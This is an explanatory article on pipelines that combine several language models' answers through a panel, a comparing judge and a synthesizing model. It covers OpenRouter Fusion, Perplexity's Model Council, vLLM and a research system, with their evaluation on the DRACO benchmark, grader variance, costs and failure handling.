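# Panel, judge and synthesizer: combining several AI answers into one

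## What a panel, a judge and a synthesizer are

A panel, judge and synthesizer pipeline uses several language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to produce one answer. The models on the panel all answer the same question without seeing each other's answers. A judge, also a language model, compares the answers and writes a report on where they agree, where they conflict and what they leave out. A synthesizer, also a language model, uses that report to write the answer the user reads. Several companies released products using versions of this design during 2026, mostly for "deep research", which means answering questions that require searching many sources and writing up the findings at length.

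### Why people ask more than one model

A language model builds its answer piece by piece and normally picks each piece with some randomness, so two runs on the same question can diverge early and produce very different answers. Web search increases the difference. OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many models through one interface, ran one model twice on the same research questions. According to Thomas in *Surpassing Frontier Performance with Fusion*, a company post from June 2026, the two runs differed in their reasoning, tool calls and choice of sources.

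Different models also fail on different tasks. Jiang, Ren and Lin (2023), in *LLM-Blender*, gave 5,000 instructions to eleven open-source models and had ChatGPT compare the answers in pairs. Vicuna ranked first most often, but on only 21.22% of the instructions. Those models are long out of date, but CIOL's *Perplexity's Model Council aims to fix the model choice problem* describes the same unevenness among the leading models of early 2026, with none reliably best across research, coding, decision-making and creative work.

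Condorcet's jury theorem, an old result about voting, gives a more formal reason. If advisers are each right more often than not, and their mistakes are independent, the majority becomes more reliable as the number of advisers grows. Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, points out that open disagreement also becomes more common. If three advisers are each right 70% of the time on a yes-or-no question, the majority is right 78% of the time, and the three split 63% of the time. With nine such advisers, the majority is right 90% of the time, and at least one adviser dissents 96% of the time.

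The turning point is an accuracy of 80%. For *n* advisers of accuracy *p*, the chance that all of them are right shrinks as *p*ⁿ, while the chance of a wrong majority shrinks roughly as (2√(*p*(1−*p*)))ⁿ, and the two rates are equal at *p* = 0.8. Below that, a large panel is more likely to look divided than to have a correct majority. Fujie concludes that a split does not by itself mean the panel has failed. (The independence assumption is a generous one. Real models often make mistakes on the same questions, a problem that goes by the name of correlated errors.)

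Somebody therefore has to work out where the panel's answers differ. The user can do this for three one-line answers, but comparing three research reports of several pages each is a lot of work, so in the pipeline the judge does it.

### What each part does

The panel can consist of different models or of repeated runs of one model. Combining repeated runs of one model is self-fusion.

In its fullest form, the judge's report has five parts. Suppose three models advise the owner of an old house on whether to replace a gas boiler with a heat pump. All three recommend insulating first, which is an agreement, a claim that all or most of the panel make. One answer puts the heat pump's yearly running cost below the boiler's and another puts it above. This is a contradiction if both assume the same house and the same energy prices, but if one used last year's tariff and the other this year's, they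 could both be right. Two answers mention a government grant and the third does not, so the grant has partial coverage. Only one answer warns about noise limits for the outdoor unit, so that warning is a unique point. No answer covers whether the house's wiring can carry the extra load, which is a blind spot, a point needed to answer the question that the whole panel missed.

A judge can find the first four kinds by comparing texts. To find a blind spot, it must rely on its own judgment of what a full answer would contain, because there is no text to point to.

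OpenRouter publishes the format of its report, which attaches model names to most findings. A contradiction appears as a topic followed by each model's stance, and a unique point appears next to the model that raised it. OpenRouter calls agreements "consensus" and unique points "unique insights".

The synthesizer writes new text, unlike a selection system, which picks one of the panel's answers and passes it on unchanged. In direct fusion, one model reads all the panel's answers and writes the final one in a single step, without the judge's report.

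### How the design developed

LLM-Blender, from June 2023, already had a comparing step and a writing step. A small trained model compared the answers two at a time, because good answers often differ so little that scoring each one separately would not show the difference. A second model then wrote a new answer from the top three. Jiang and colleagues added the writing step because selection can never do better than the best answer in the pool. But the comparison produced only a ranking, so the second model had no account of where the three answers conflicted.

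Later research designs included Mixture-of-Agents, which passes answers through successive layers of models. Around 22 November 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, released a hobby project named LLM Council. Language Log's *LLM Council* (2025) reproduces his description, in which several models answer, they "review and rank each other's work", and a "Chairman LLM" writes the final response. Ordinary commercial models did every job from instructions alone, without a specially trained ranker. According to VentureBeat's *A weekend vibe code hack by Andrej Karpathy*, the reviewing models received the answers without the names of the models that wrote them, and the chairman received the question, all the answers and the rankings.

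Karpathy tried the program on book chapters. The models consistently rated GPT-5.1 highly and ranked Claude last, while he found GPT-5.1 too wordy and preferred Gemini. This is one reader's impression, but it was an early sign that models' ratings of each other's answers can differ from a user's.

Perplexity, an AI search company, turned the idea into a paid product called Model Council, which AlgeriaTech says launched on 5 February 2026. It sends a question to three models at once. A fourth model then compares their answers, resolves differences where it can and writes one response, so it is both judge and synthesizer. Perplexity also added a comparison to the final response, which shows users where the models agreed and where they differed so that they can look further into any differences, as Shapiro reports in *Perplexity Launches “Model Council” to Cross-Validate AI Answers Across Top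 Models*.

Council, a mode of Microsoft 365 Copilot's deep research agent, Researcher, has a panel and a judge but no synthesizer. One Anthropic model and one OpenAI model each write a complete report, and a separate judge summarizes where the two agree, where they diverge and what each contributes alone. *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), the announcement of 30 March, lists differences in magnitude, framing and interpretation among the things the judge looks for. Users can then choose one report or combine insights from both, according to Microsoft's help page, which calls the mode Model Council. The announcement also introduced Critique, which has no panel because only one model answers the question, and another reviews and improves its draft.

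OpenRouter's Fusion, which Thomas (2026) announced on 29 May in *Surpassing Frontier Performance with Model Fusion*, combines all the parts. The panel searches the web and answers in parallel, the judge writes the five-part report, and the model the user originally called writes the answer from it. The June version of the post added a test of self-fusion. By 16 June, the makers of vLLM Semantic Router, open-source software that directs requests to different models, had built their own version of Fusion with the same five headings, which they describe in vLLM's *Beyond One Model* (2026).

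*An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (Wu, Li and colleagues, September 2026) describes a research version that separates the roles further. The synthesizer receives the question and the judge's report but none of the panel's answers, so it can restore what the judge leaves out only from its own knowledge. Because the system saves the report, a reviewer can check whether a missing detail disappeared during the comparison or during the writing.

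### The judge and the grader

Published accounts of these systems use "judge" for two different models. One compares the panel's answers as part of the pipeline, and the other is a model outside the pipeline that scores finished answers for a benchmark, a standard set of test questions. The second is better called a grader.

Thomas and gauravanand each use "judge model", within a single post, for both the grader and the model inside the system. Wu and colleagues use "judge" only for the grader and call the inside model the "analyst". OpenRouter's terms differ between two of its own pages. In its documentation page, *Fusion Router*, an "analyst model" compares the answers and the user's model writes the final one. On its product page, *Fusion*, a "judge model" does both.

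A judge receives several answers and no answer key, while a grader receives one finished answer and a detailed list of what it should contain. A judge's mistake can change what the user reads, but a grader's mistake changes only the published score. Wu and colleagues used a grader that took no part in producing answers. In OpenRouter's June test, the grader was Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was also on one of the panels. Thomas reports that the grading was checked with a Claude model but gives no scores from that check.

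### DRACO, the benchmark behind most of the evidence

OpenRouter, Microsoft, and Wu and colleagues all tested their systems on DRACO, a set of 100 research questions that Zhong, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *DRACO* in February 2026. A team at Perplexity created it with Jeremy Yang, a Harvard Business School professor, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The AI Deep Research Race Has a New Leaderboard*.

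The questions began as real requests to Perplexity's own research product. The team sampled 1,000 difficult English requests from September and October 2025, counting a request as difficult if the user gave a thumbs-down or complained later. A language model removed personal details and made the requests more specific, for instance by adding a profession for the asker, a span of years or a comparison between countries. After filtering, the team drew 100 questions in ten domains. Finance has the most, with 20; law and medicine have six each.

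Every question has its own rubric, a checklist with an average of 39.3 criteria. Twenty-six domain experts wrote the rubrics with help from a language model. About half of the criteria concern factual accuracy, and the rest cover breadth and depth, presentation and citations. Each criterion has a weight. Of the benchmark's 3,934 criteria, 415 describe faults and have negative weights, typically −10 to −25, but as low as −500 for dangerous medical advice.

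The grader marks each criterion as met or unmet. The score is the sum of the weights of the met criteria divided by the sum of the positive weights, with a floor of 0% and a ceiling of 100%. Suppose a rubric has positive criteria worth 10, 10 and 5 and one fault worth −10. An answer that meets both ten-point criteria gets 20 out of 25, or 80%. If it also has the fault, it gets 40%. Because of the floor, even an error worth −500 can only reduce the score for its own question to zero, which lowers the average over 100 questions by at most one percentage point.

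Perplexity's product came first in the company's own test, which is a reason for some caution, but parts of the test's design put the product at a disadvantage. The sample consisted of requests where Perplexity's users had been unhappy, and the team sent a question back for revision if the product scored above 90% on it.

Scores depend heavily on the grader. Zhong and colleagues had three models grade the same systems:

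| System | GPT-5.2 as grader | Gemini 3 Pro as grader | Claude Sonnet 4.5 as grader | Gap between lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, running on Opus 4.6 | 50.4 | 70.5 | 75.5 | 25.1 |
| Perplexity, running on Opus 4.5 | 43.3 | 67.2 | 70.3 | 27.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.7 | 59.8 | 70.1 | 27.4 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 37.8 | 59.0 | 61.4 | 23.6 |
| OpenAI o3 | 31.7 | 52.1 | 49.4 | 20.4 |
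| Claude Opus 4.5 | 31.9 | 46.7 | 58.7 | 26.8 |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 25.3 | 41.9 | 41.7 | 16.6 |

OpenRouter reports in its posts that scores shift by 10 to 25 points between graders. The shift in the table is somewhat larger, with about 17 to 27 points between the lowest and highest scores that graders gave the same system. Repeated runs of the main grader, Gemini 3 Pro, varied by less than half a point, so averaging more runs of one grader does not reduce the difference between graders.

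The ranking changes much less from grader to grader. All three graders put the same four systems on top in the same order, and lower down only OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4.5 swapped places. The gaps between systems varied more. Perplexity's best system beat plain Claude Opus 4.6 by 10.7 points when Gemini 3 Pro graded and by 5.4 when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. The Claude grader also gave the two plain Claude systems 10 and 12 points more than the Gemini grader did, while no other system gained more than 5. This is consistent with a grader favouring its own family of models, but three graders are too few to tell.

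The rubrics are public, so answers can also leak. When OpenRouter gave its panel web search, the models came across the grading rubric online. Thomas attributes this to coincidental search terms and says the company blocked the relevant sites before producing the results in the June post.

Users of DRACO have since changed its scoring in different ways. Microsoft kept the published protocol and chose GPT-5.2, the strictest of the three graders, so its scores should be compared with the first column of scores in the table. OpenRouter used a newer Gemini model as grader. Wu and colleagues gave their models no web search, used a DeepSeek model as grader, and replaced met and unmet with a scale from 0 to 4. Their pipeline scored 70.98 and OpenRouter's best panel scored 69.0, but because the scoring differed, we can't tell from these scores which pipeline is better.

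## The pipeline step by step

An invented question can show what each step of the pipeline produces. A battery stores 100 megawatt-hours (MWh) of energy. Its inverter, which converts the battery's output into usable current, can deliver at most 50 megawatts (MW), and the connected load draws 40 MW. How long does the battery last?

### The panel's answers

In OpenRouter's Fusion, an ordinary model first reads the request and decides whether using a panel is worthwhile. If so, it calls Fusion as a tool, as it might call a web search. Fusion returns the result to the same model, which is also the synthesizer.

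OpenRouter allows between one and eight panel models and by default uses the latest Claude Opus, GPT and Gemini Pro. Every panel model gets the same user prompt. Each can search the web and open pages for up to eight steps by default before it has to write its answer, and users can raise that limit to 16. Users can also cap the length of each model's output, including its reasoning, so that long reasoning doesn't use up the model's whole allowance before it writes anything visible.

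The panel models in vLLM Semantic Router cannot search. They answer from the conversation so far, including the results of any earlier searches. Wu and colleagues also give the panel no tools in Standard Council, their research system. They instruct the models to address every part of the question, name the published work they rely on without inventing citations, and say so when they cannot establish a fact from memory.

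Not every system supports self-fusion. According to the vLLM development request *make Fusion adaptive and support repeated self-sampling* (August 2026), the router removes duplicate names from the panel list, so a user who lists the same model three times gets only one answer from it. The request proposes a separate setting for the number of answers per model.

Suppose three models answer the battery question. Answer A is 2 hours (100 divided by 50). Answer B is 2.5 hours (100 divided by 40). Answer C is also 2.5 hours, with a note that the time would be 2.25 hours if only 90% of the stored energy were usable. None of the answers includes the fact that batteries lose capacity as they age.

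### The judge's report

The judge now receives the question and all three answers. In OpenRouter's system it returns its report as JSON, a text format that programs can read, with five fields. In short form:

```
consensus:         [ claim ]
contradictions:    [ { topic, stances: [ { model, stance } ] } ]
partial_coverage:  [ { models, point } ]
unique_insights:   [ { model, insight } ]
blind_spots:       [ topic ]
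```

Square brackets mark a list, which can have any number of entries or none.

The fields hold, in order, the agreements, contradictions, points with partial coverage, unique points and blind spots. Entries under `consensus` don't name the models, so a claim that all three made looks the same as one that only two made. The `contradictions` section has no field for which position is right.

The format also has no field for sources. OpenRouter's judge can search the web while comparing the answers, so it could look up a disputed figure, but it would have to put what it found in the text of a claim or a stance.

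A correct report on the battery answers would look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| `consensus` | The running time is the stored energy, 100 MWh, divided by a power in MW. |
| `contradictions` | Topic: how long the battery lasts with this load. Model A's stance: 2 hours, dividing by the inverter's limit of 50 MW. Model B's stance: 2.5 hours, dividing by the load of 40 MW. Model C's stance: 2.5 hours if all the energy is usable. |
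| `partial_coverage` | (none) |
| `unique_insights` | Model C: if only 90% of the energy is usable, the time is 2.25 hours. |
| `blind_spots` | Loss of capacity with age. |

The 2.5-hour figure belongs under `contradictions` because model A's answer contradicts it. Two of the three models gave that figure, which is "most" of the panel, so a judge could list it under `consensus`. But listing it only there would hide the disagreement from the synthesizer.

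The 2.25 hours in answer C does not contradict the 2.5 hours, because the two figures assume different amounts of usable energy. The judge has to include that assumption with the number. If it wrote only "2.25 hours", the report would appear to contain a third rival answer.

`partial_coverage` is empty because, with three answers, a point belongs there only if two models make it and the third omits it. Here, B and C give the same figure, but A contradicts it.

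### The final answer

The synthesizer has to settle the disagreement, since OpenRouter's format leaves it open. The question is about a load of 40 MW. The inverter's 50 MW is a ceiling on what it can deliver, and the load is below that ceiling, so the limit has no effect. Answer A worked out how long the battery would last at full output, which nobody asked. The final answer could read:

> The battery lasts 2.5 hours (100 MWh ÷ 40 MW), assuming all 100 MWh is usable. The inverter's 50 MW limit does not shorten this, because the load is only 40 MW. If 90% of the energy is usable, the battery lasts 2.25 hours. An older battery may hold less than its original 100 MWh, so it's worth checking its present capacity.

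A majority vote would also have produced 2.5 hours here, but it would have lost the condition from answer C and could not have added the warning about age. The warning stays general because the report contains only a topic, with no figure for how much capacity the battery has lost.

The answer also doesn't mention the panel. Wu and colleagues tell their writer to leave out the candidates, the analyst and the process of combining answers. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on the continual training of large models, includes a similar instruction in its prompt for direct fusion. Without it, phrases such as "combining the best of both responses" appear in the output. The Thomson prompt also restricts the model to the format the original task requires, because the model otherwise copies the formatting of the answers it reads.

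### Three systems compared

OpenRouter Fusion, vLLM Semantic Router and Standard Council differ in what the panel, the judge and the synthesizer can see and do.

| | OpenRouter Fusion | vLLM Semantic Router | Standard Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel | Can search the web | Text only | Text only |
| Judge | Can search the web | Text only | Text only |
| Judge's report | JSON with five fields | Structured report under the same five headings | Free text under seven headings |
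| What the synthesizer gets from earlier steps | Report and raw answers | Report | Report, never the raw answers |
| Synthesizer's tools | Any that the user's request includes | Any that the user's request includes | None |

Wu and colleagues describe their system with two equations:

*Z* = *A*(*X*, *C*)

*Y* = *W*(*X*, *Z*)

*X* is the question and *C* is the set of three panel answers. The analyst *A* (the judge) turns both into the report *Z*. The writer *W* (the synthesizer) turns the question and the report into the final answer *Y*. The second equation does not include *C*, so if the analyst left out the 90% condition, the writer could not recover it from answer C.

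In the same notation, direct fusion is *Y* = *W*(*X*, *C*). OpenRouter's final step is *Y* = *W*(*X*, *C*, *Z*), because OpenRouter returns the raw answers along with the report. Its synthesizer can go back to answer C and recover the condition, or detect that the judge misread answer A. But given a tidy report, it may not reread three long answers.

Standard Council makes up for the missing answers with a much fuller report. Its seven headings are:

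1. what the task requires
2. the relevant claims and evidence, labelled by answer
3. agreements and complementary material
4. disagreements, with a resolution or a statement that the matter is uncertain
5. calculations and assumptions
6. sources that the answers name
7. an outline of the final answer, with its content filled in

In the battery example, the verdict that 40 MW is the right divisor would fit under the fourth heading, and the assumption about usable energy under the fifth. There is no heading for blind spots, but an analyst that identified the missing point about age could still put it in the outline. The reports average 7,150 words, about 50% longer than the final answers, which average 4,746.

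Free text also lets the analyst tell the writer how to use a figure. For a DRACO question about New Zealand's structural-steel market, one panel answer included a table of employment by year. The analyst told the writer to present the table as a rough range and not as official data. The final answer then described the figures as "a triangulation range, not a verbatim Stats NZ extract" (Stats NZ is the country's statistics office). OpenRouter's format has no obvious place for such an instruction, but its synthesizer has access to the original table.

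Wu and colleagues also tell the analyst that agreement among the answers does not by itself prove them true, whereas OpenRouter describes consensus as "higher-confidence". The two systems could therefore pass on the same shared claim with different weight.

vLLM restricts tools for the panel and the judge but not for the final call. That call can return a request to use a tool, such as a web search, instead of an answer. The user's software runs the search and sends the results back, and the next round starts with those results in the conversation, where the panel can see them. One advantage is that only one model can act. If the tool sends emails or edits files, a panel of three with access to it might do the same thing three times. But the panel's first answers come before any new search, and each further search means another round. If every round goes through Fusion, a question that needs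 two searches, one after the other, takes three rounds. With three panel models, that is 15 model calls.

All three systems can use the same model as judge and synthesizer, and often do. Standard Council uses Grok 4.6 for both, in separate calls with different instructions. vLLM uses its judge model for both calls. When a user calls Fusion by its own name, OpenRouter has the judge model write the answer too. When a user adds Fusion to another model, that model also becomes the judge unless the user picks a different one. So if the shared model doesn't know that a battery's inverter limit is only a ceiling, it could get this wrong in the judge's report and then fail to catch the mistake when it writes the answer.

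The order and labelling of the answers also differ. Standard Council removes the panel models' names and labels the answers A, B and C, but the order is always GPT, Gemini, Claude. If the analyst tends to favour the first answer, GPT benefits on all 100 questions. The Thomson prompt shuffles the answers, which spreads the benefit of any such preference across the models. OpenRouter's report names the models, which helps anyone checking the report but could also influence a synthesizer that tends to favour a particular model.

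### Letting a program find the agreements

Some systems don't need a judge to compare prose. *The Star Chamber*, a February 2026 post on the Mozilla.ai blog, describes a tool that asks several models to review the same code. Each model has to return its findings in a fixed format, with the file and line number, a category such as correctness or architecture, the severity, a description and a suggested fix. The tool then groups the findings by location and category. It labels them consensus issues if every model reported them, majority issues if at least two but not all did, and individual observations if only one did.

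This grouping is easy to check, and a program won't skip a finding halfway down a list. But it suits code reviews better than research reports, because two reviews of the same code can point to the same line number, while two reports may make the same point in different words, places and units. Even in code, grouping by line number and category alone would merge different faults that share both. A program also can't report a fault that every model missed.

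### When a model fails

Using several models creates more ways for the pipeline to fail. A provider may be overloaded, or a model may return nothing. OpenRouter continues if at least one panel model succeeds. It marks the result as "ok" and lists which models failed and why.

If the judge fails or returns invalid JSON, OpenRouter still marks the result as "ok". It leaves out the judge's report and passes the raw answers to the synthesizer, which amounts to direct fusion. OpenRouter returns an error only if no useful output remains. Possible causes include the failure of every panel model, and there are separate codes for cases where lack of credit or a provider's rate limit contributed. The synthesizer can then answer the question alone.

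This keeps the service running, but "ok" covers very different situations. If two of three panel models fail, OpenRouter still counts the run as a success, and everything in the remaining model's answer qualifies as a point on which "all" the models agree. Consensus claims don't list the models behind them, so the list of failed models is the only sign that the consensus comes from a single model.

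*Reasoning Jury* (2026) is a paper on using several models to find faults in another model's reasoning. In one of its modes, a fault counts as agreed if nobody contests it or if a majority of the jurors that succeeded endorses it. With five jurors, a majority is three. If two fail and the threshold stays at three, the remaining jurors have to be unanimous, which makes the rule unintentionally stricter. Recalculating lowers the threshold to two. An agreed fault may then have the support of only two models, so readers still need to know how many took part.

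vLLM lets the operator choose. With the setting `skip`, the pipeline continues with the remaining answers and records which models failed. With `fail`, it stops at the first failure. If the software can't parse the judge's report, vLLM keeps the text and marks it as faulty, and the final call can work from the panel's raw answers.

Without a report, Standard Council's writer has less to work with, because it receives only the question. An operator could then give it the raw answers, but that would be a different pipeline from the one Wu and colleagues tested.

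A model that never finishes can also hold up the judge, which has to wait for its answer. When Star Chamber's developer had the tool review its own code, two of the three models flagged that one stuck call could block the whole review indefinitely. He fixed this, and the sample settings in his post give each provider 60 seconds. A pipeline can also start the next step once enough answers have arrived. vLLM's *Micro-Agent* (2026) describes this for a related method called ReMoM, which collects several attempts at a problem and has a model combine them. If the combining step fails, ReMoM returns the best valid attempt.

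### No panels inside panels

OpenRouter and vLLM both prevent a Fusion request from starting another one inside it, because the number of calls would multiply. A three-model panel and a judge make four calls. If each of those calls could start its own panel and judge, that would add 16 calls, and the next level would add another 64.

OpenRouter attaches a depth marker to the calls inside Fusion, and does not offer the Fusion tool to models whose calls carry that marker. It also rejects a second call to Fusion within the same turn. vLLM rejects any of Fusion's own names as a panel model or judge. Otherwise a user could create a loop by accident, since Fusion looks like an ordinary model.

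### When to use the panel

The battery question takes one division, so it doesn't need a panel. OpenRouter calls Fusion "overkill" for short tactical prompts and recommends the panel for research, expert critique, comparisons, and questions where a mistake would be worse than paying for a few extra model calls.

In OpenRouter's system, the model that receives the request decides whether to call the Fusion tool, based on a description of the tool's purpose. A model that is confidently wrong, like the one behind answer A, may therefore not call it. Users can require a tool call on every request, but OpenRouter warns that the model may call a different tool if the request includes others. The response record shows whether Fusion ran.

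vLLM's router decides before any model has answered. It classifies the request by features such as its subject and difficulty, and the operator writes rules that use the result. The example in vLLM's announcement sends a request to Fusion if it is about research and also needs hard reasoning. Rules can take privacy and cost into account as well, for instance by keeping a sensitive request on the operator's own machines. Users who ask for Fusion by name still go through the rules. If no Fusion rule matches and they haven't supplied a panel of their own, they get an error, so they never receive a single model's answer by mistake.

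The router can also choose methods other than Fusion. One starts with a cheap model and moves to the next model only if confidence in the answer is too low. It estimates that confidence from the probabilities the model gave to its own words or from a separate check. For multiple-choice science questions, where the answer has to end in a single letter, vLLM uses ReMoM. The vLLM project considers Fusion more useful when there are several plausible lines of reasoning and it helps to see how they differ.

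The August development request would combine these ideas. The router would first get a cheap answer or a confidence estimate, then return a direct answer, use a smaller panel or run the full one. This might identify some easy questions that the rules had classed as hard. The router could still miss a confident mistake in the cheap answer.

### What it costs

With *N* panel models, vLLM's Fusion makes *N* + 2 calls: one for each panel model, one for the report and one for the final answer. Standard Council has three panel models, so it makes five calls for each question. Direct fusion with the same panel makes four, because it has no report. OpenRouter counts *N* panel calls and one judge call on top of the user's normal request. It estimates that using three panel models costs roughly four to five times as much as a single answer.

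Searching adds steps inside those calls. At OpenRouter's default limit, three panel models and a judge can take up to 32 search or page-reading steps in total.

To measure the cost of the report, Wu and colleagues gave the same three panel answers to Standard Council and to direct fusion. Grok wrote the final answer in both cases. The table shows averages per question. Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write, and providers usually charge by the token.

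| | Standard Council | Direct fusion |
|---|---|---|
| Calls after the panel has answered | 2 | 1 |
| Tokens read in those calls | 36,201 | 23,055 |
| Tokens written in those calls | 26,471 | 8,642 |
| Time for those calls | 480 seconds | 142 seconds |
| Tokens written, including the panel | 70,413 | 52,584 |
| Words in the final answer | 4,746 | 4,101 |

After the panel has answered, Standard Council writes about three times as many tokens as direct fusion. Almost all of the difference is the analyst's report, which averages 17,950 tokens. The writer averages 8,521, slightly fewer than direct fusion uses in its one call. Over the whole pipeline, Standard Council writes only about a third more tokens, because both methods use the same three panel answers, which total about 44,000 tokens.

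The wait is harder to reduce than the number of tokens. Panel models can run at the same time, but the judge can't start until they have all answered, and the writer can't start until the judge's report is ready. Wu and colleagues reused saved panel answers, so they didn't time the whole pipeline in a single run, but their separate timings allow a rough estimate. Claude, one of the three panel models, took 348 seconds on average, or just under 6 minutes, by itself. Adding the later calls brings the total to at least 14 minutes for Standard Council and 8 minutes for direct fusion.

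OpenRouter offers a faster version, `fusion-flash`, whose panel models have similar response times. This helps because one slow model delays the whole panel, but the two steps after the panel remain. vLLM's August request suggests testing a single call in which the judge writes a short report and then the final answer. It also notes that when users switched off the report, the software at the time only hid it from the output, and still made the judge call and charged for it.

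Token counts don't translate directly into money because prices differ between models, and Wu and colleagues recorded no prices. *Model Fusion*, a post by LiteLLM, a company that makes software for connecting to many models, does report costs. The company ran a three-model panel on 21 tasks that involved working in a computer terminal. The total was about $92, of which Claude Fable 5 accounted for $70 and the other two panel models together for $21. Fable 5 was on the panel and was also the synthesizer on 167 of 169 turns. LiteLLM concludes that the way to save money is to change the synthesizer, not shrink the panel. That is consistent with this run, but Fable 5's $70 includes the answers it wrote as a panel member, so the bill doesn't show what the synthesis alone cost.

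Costs rise much further if the models also debate. *pAI/MSc* (Abdelmoneum, Beneventano and Poggio, 2026) describes a system that turns a research idea into a draft paper. In its "counsel" mode, three models work separately on some of the stages and criticize each other's work over several rounds, and a fourth model then combines the results. The paper puts a typical run with counsel at $50 to $200 and two to five hours, compared with $10 to $40 and 30 to 90 minutes without it. OpenRouter, vLLM and Standard Council avoid that expense because each panel model answers only once per round.

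## How much better combined answers score, and why

On DRACO, panels have scored from slightly below their best member to almost 22 points above it. OpenRouter tested Fusion on DRACO in May and June 2026. On 17 June, TrustedRouter, which also gives access to many models, published *New SOTA* (2026), a post describing an attempt to reproduce the June results and then beat them with a larger panel. Wu and colleagues tested Standard Council on DRACO in September.

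In the table, Opus and Fable are Claude models from Anthropic. The budget panel consists of three cheaper models: Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The five-model panel adds GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 to those three. "Best member" means the panel model that scored highest on its own in the same test.

| Test | Panel | Synthesizer | Panel's score | Best member alone | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
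| OpenRouter, May | Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 | 66.0 | 60.4 | +5.6 |
| OpenRouter, May | Budget | Gemini 3 Flash | 63.8 | 42.0 | +21.8 |
| OpenRouter, June | Opus 4.8 twice | Opus 4.8 | 65.5 | 58.8 | +6.7 |
| OpenRouter, June | Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 | 67.6 | 60.0 | +7.6 |
| OpenRouter, June | Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Opus 4.8 | 68.3 | 60.0 | +8.3 |
| OpenRouter, June | Fable 5, GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 | 69.0 | 65.3 | +3.7 |
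| OpenRouter, June | Budget | Opus 4.8 | 64.7 | 60.3 | +4.4 |
| TrustedRouter | Five models | Opus 4.8 | 70.6 | 63.0 | +7.6 |
| TrustedRouter | Five models | GPT-5.5 | 62.2 | 63.0 | −0.8 |
| TrustedRouter | Budget | Opus 4.8 | 62.6 | 59.9 | +2.7 |
| Standard Council | GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5 | Grok 4.6 | 71.0 | 70.5 | +0.5 |

Compared with a single model, a panel makes more attempts, usually with different models, and uses far more computation. It also adds a judge's report and a rewriting step, sometimes using a model stronger than some on the panel. Any of these differences could raise the score, and few of the tests change only one of them.

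### How large a difference has to be

Thomas averaged three gradings of every answer, which reduces variation in the grading. But a second run of the same model can produce a noticeably better or worse report, and he gives no margin of error. TrustedRouter's rerun gives a rough idea of how much scores can vary. It included six of the single models that OpenRouter had tested in June, and their scores changed by 0.4 to 3.6 points. For example, GPT-5.5 rose from 60.0 to 63.0, and Kimi K2.6 fell from 53.7 to 50.1. Some of this probably comes from the setup, since TrustedRouter graded each answer only once and used its own software to run the models. Even so, gaps of one or two points between rows of the table are too small to interpret, including the 1.6-point gap behind TrustedRouter's claim to have beaten OpenRouter's best panel.

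Both Fable scores cover only 93 of the 100 questions that the other scores cover, because Fable 5's content filters blocked seven and Thomas left those out. If the seven counted as zeros, Fable alone would fall from 65.3 to 60.7. The budget panel, which Thomas describes as within 1% of Fable's score at half the cost, would then be four points ahead of it.

DRACO's rubrics leaked into OpenRouter's web searches, which is another reason for caution. The leak would probably favour panels, because several models run more searches than one, and any model that finds the rubric can pass its contents to the synthesizer. OpenRouter blocked the rubric sites for every model with one settings change, since its search and page-opening tools both accept a list of sites to exclude. Thomas did not mention the leak in the May post, so some of the May answers may have benefited from it. TrustedRouter also blocked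 the benchmark's sites, and published its search records so others can check that no model visited them. Even with these blocks, a model could still find a copy of a rubric on an unrelated site.

The setup can matter more than the panel, as the budget panel's two results show:

| | May | June |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash alone | 42.0 | 43.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro alone | 40.6 | 60.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 alone | 27.3 | 53.7 |
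| Panel of all three | 63.8 | 64.7 |
| Panel's lead over its best member | 21.8 | 4.4 |

The panel's own score barely moved, but its lead shrank by more than 17 points because two of its members' solo scores changed. Between the two runs, OpenRouter went from letting the models search and open pages in May to giving them three tools in June. It also replaced Gemini 3 Flash with Opus 4.8 as the panel's synthesizer, and by June it had blocked the rubric sites. DeepSeek's June score surprised Thomas, and neither post explains why DeepSeek gained 20 points and Gemini 3 Flash only one. The May lead of 21.8 points is therefore weak evidence for panels, since much of it may reflect single models having trouble with their tools.

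### A second attempt by the same model

In OpenRouter's June results for self-fusion, two runs of Opus 4.8, with Opus 4.8 also writing the final answer, scored 65.5, compared with 58.8 for one run. Replacing the second Opus run with GPT-5.5 raised the score to 67.6. So self-fusion achieved about three quarters of the two-model panel's gain over a single Opus run.

Thomas concludes that a meaningful part of Fusion's benefit comes from the synthesis step itself. That is plausible, but the self-fusion run also included a second round of research and a judge's report, and either could account for some of the 6.7 points. Elsewhere in the post, Thomas suggests that Opus scored no better than DeepSeek because it needs many tool calls to do well and the benchmark's fixed limit held it back. If so, and if the limit applied to each run separately, self-fusion may have helped partly by giving Opus twice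 as many searches. A single Opus run with double the limit would have tested this, as would sending one Opus answer through the judge and the synthesizer, but OpenRouter published neither result.

Kim (2026), in *Where Do LLM Ensemble Gains Come From?*, ran a version of the second test on short factual questions. One model, the aggregator, answered 200 questions from the FRAMES benchmark without access to documents. Kim gave it either no other answer, one answer from a panel model, three copies of that answer, or answers from three different panel models. Kim did this with a weak panel and a strong one, and averaged the one-answer and three-copy results over the three members of each panel.

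| What the aggregator saw | Correct with the weak panel | Correct with the strong panel |
|---|---|---|
| No other answer | 46.5% | 46.5% |
| One answer | 45.2% | 55.3% |
| Three copies of one answer | 38.8% | 58.7% |
| Three different answers | 41.5% | 62.0% |

With the strong panel, the total gain was 15.5 points, and more than half of it came from seeing a single answer. Repeating that answer added about three points, and replacing the copies with different answers added about three more. Having several models therefore added 6.7 points compared with seeing one answer, and 3.3 compared with seeing three copies of it.

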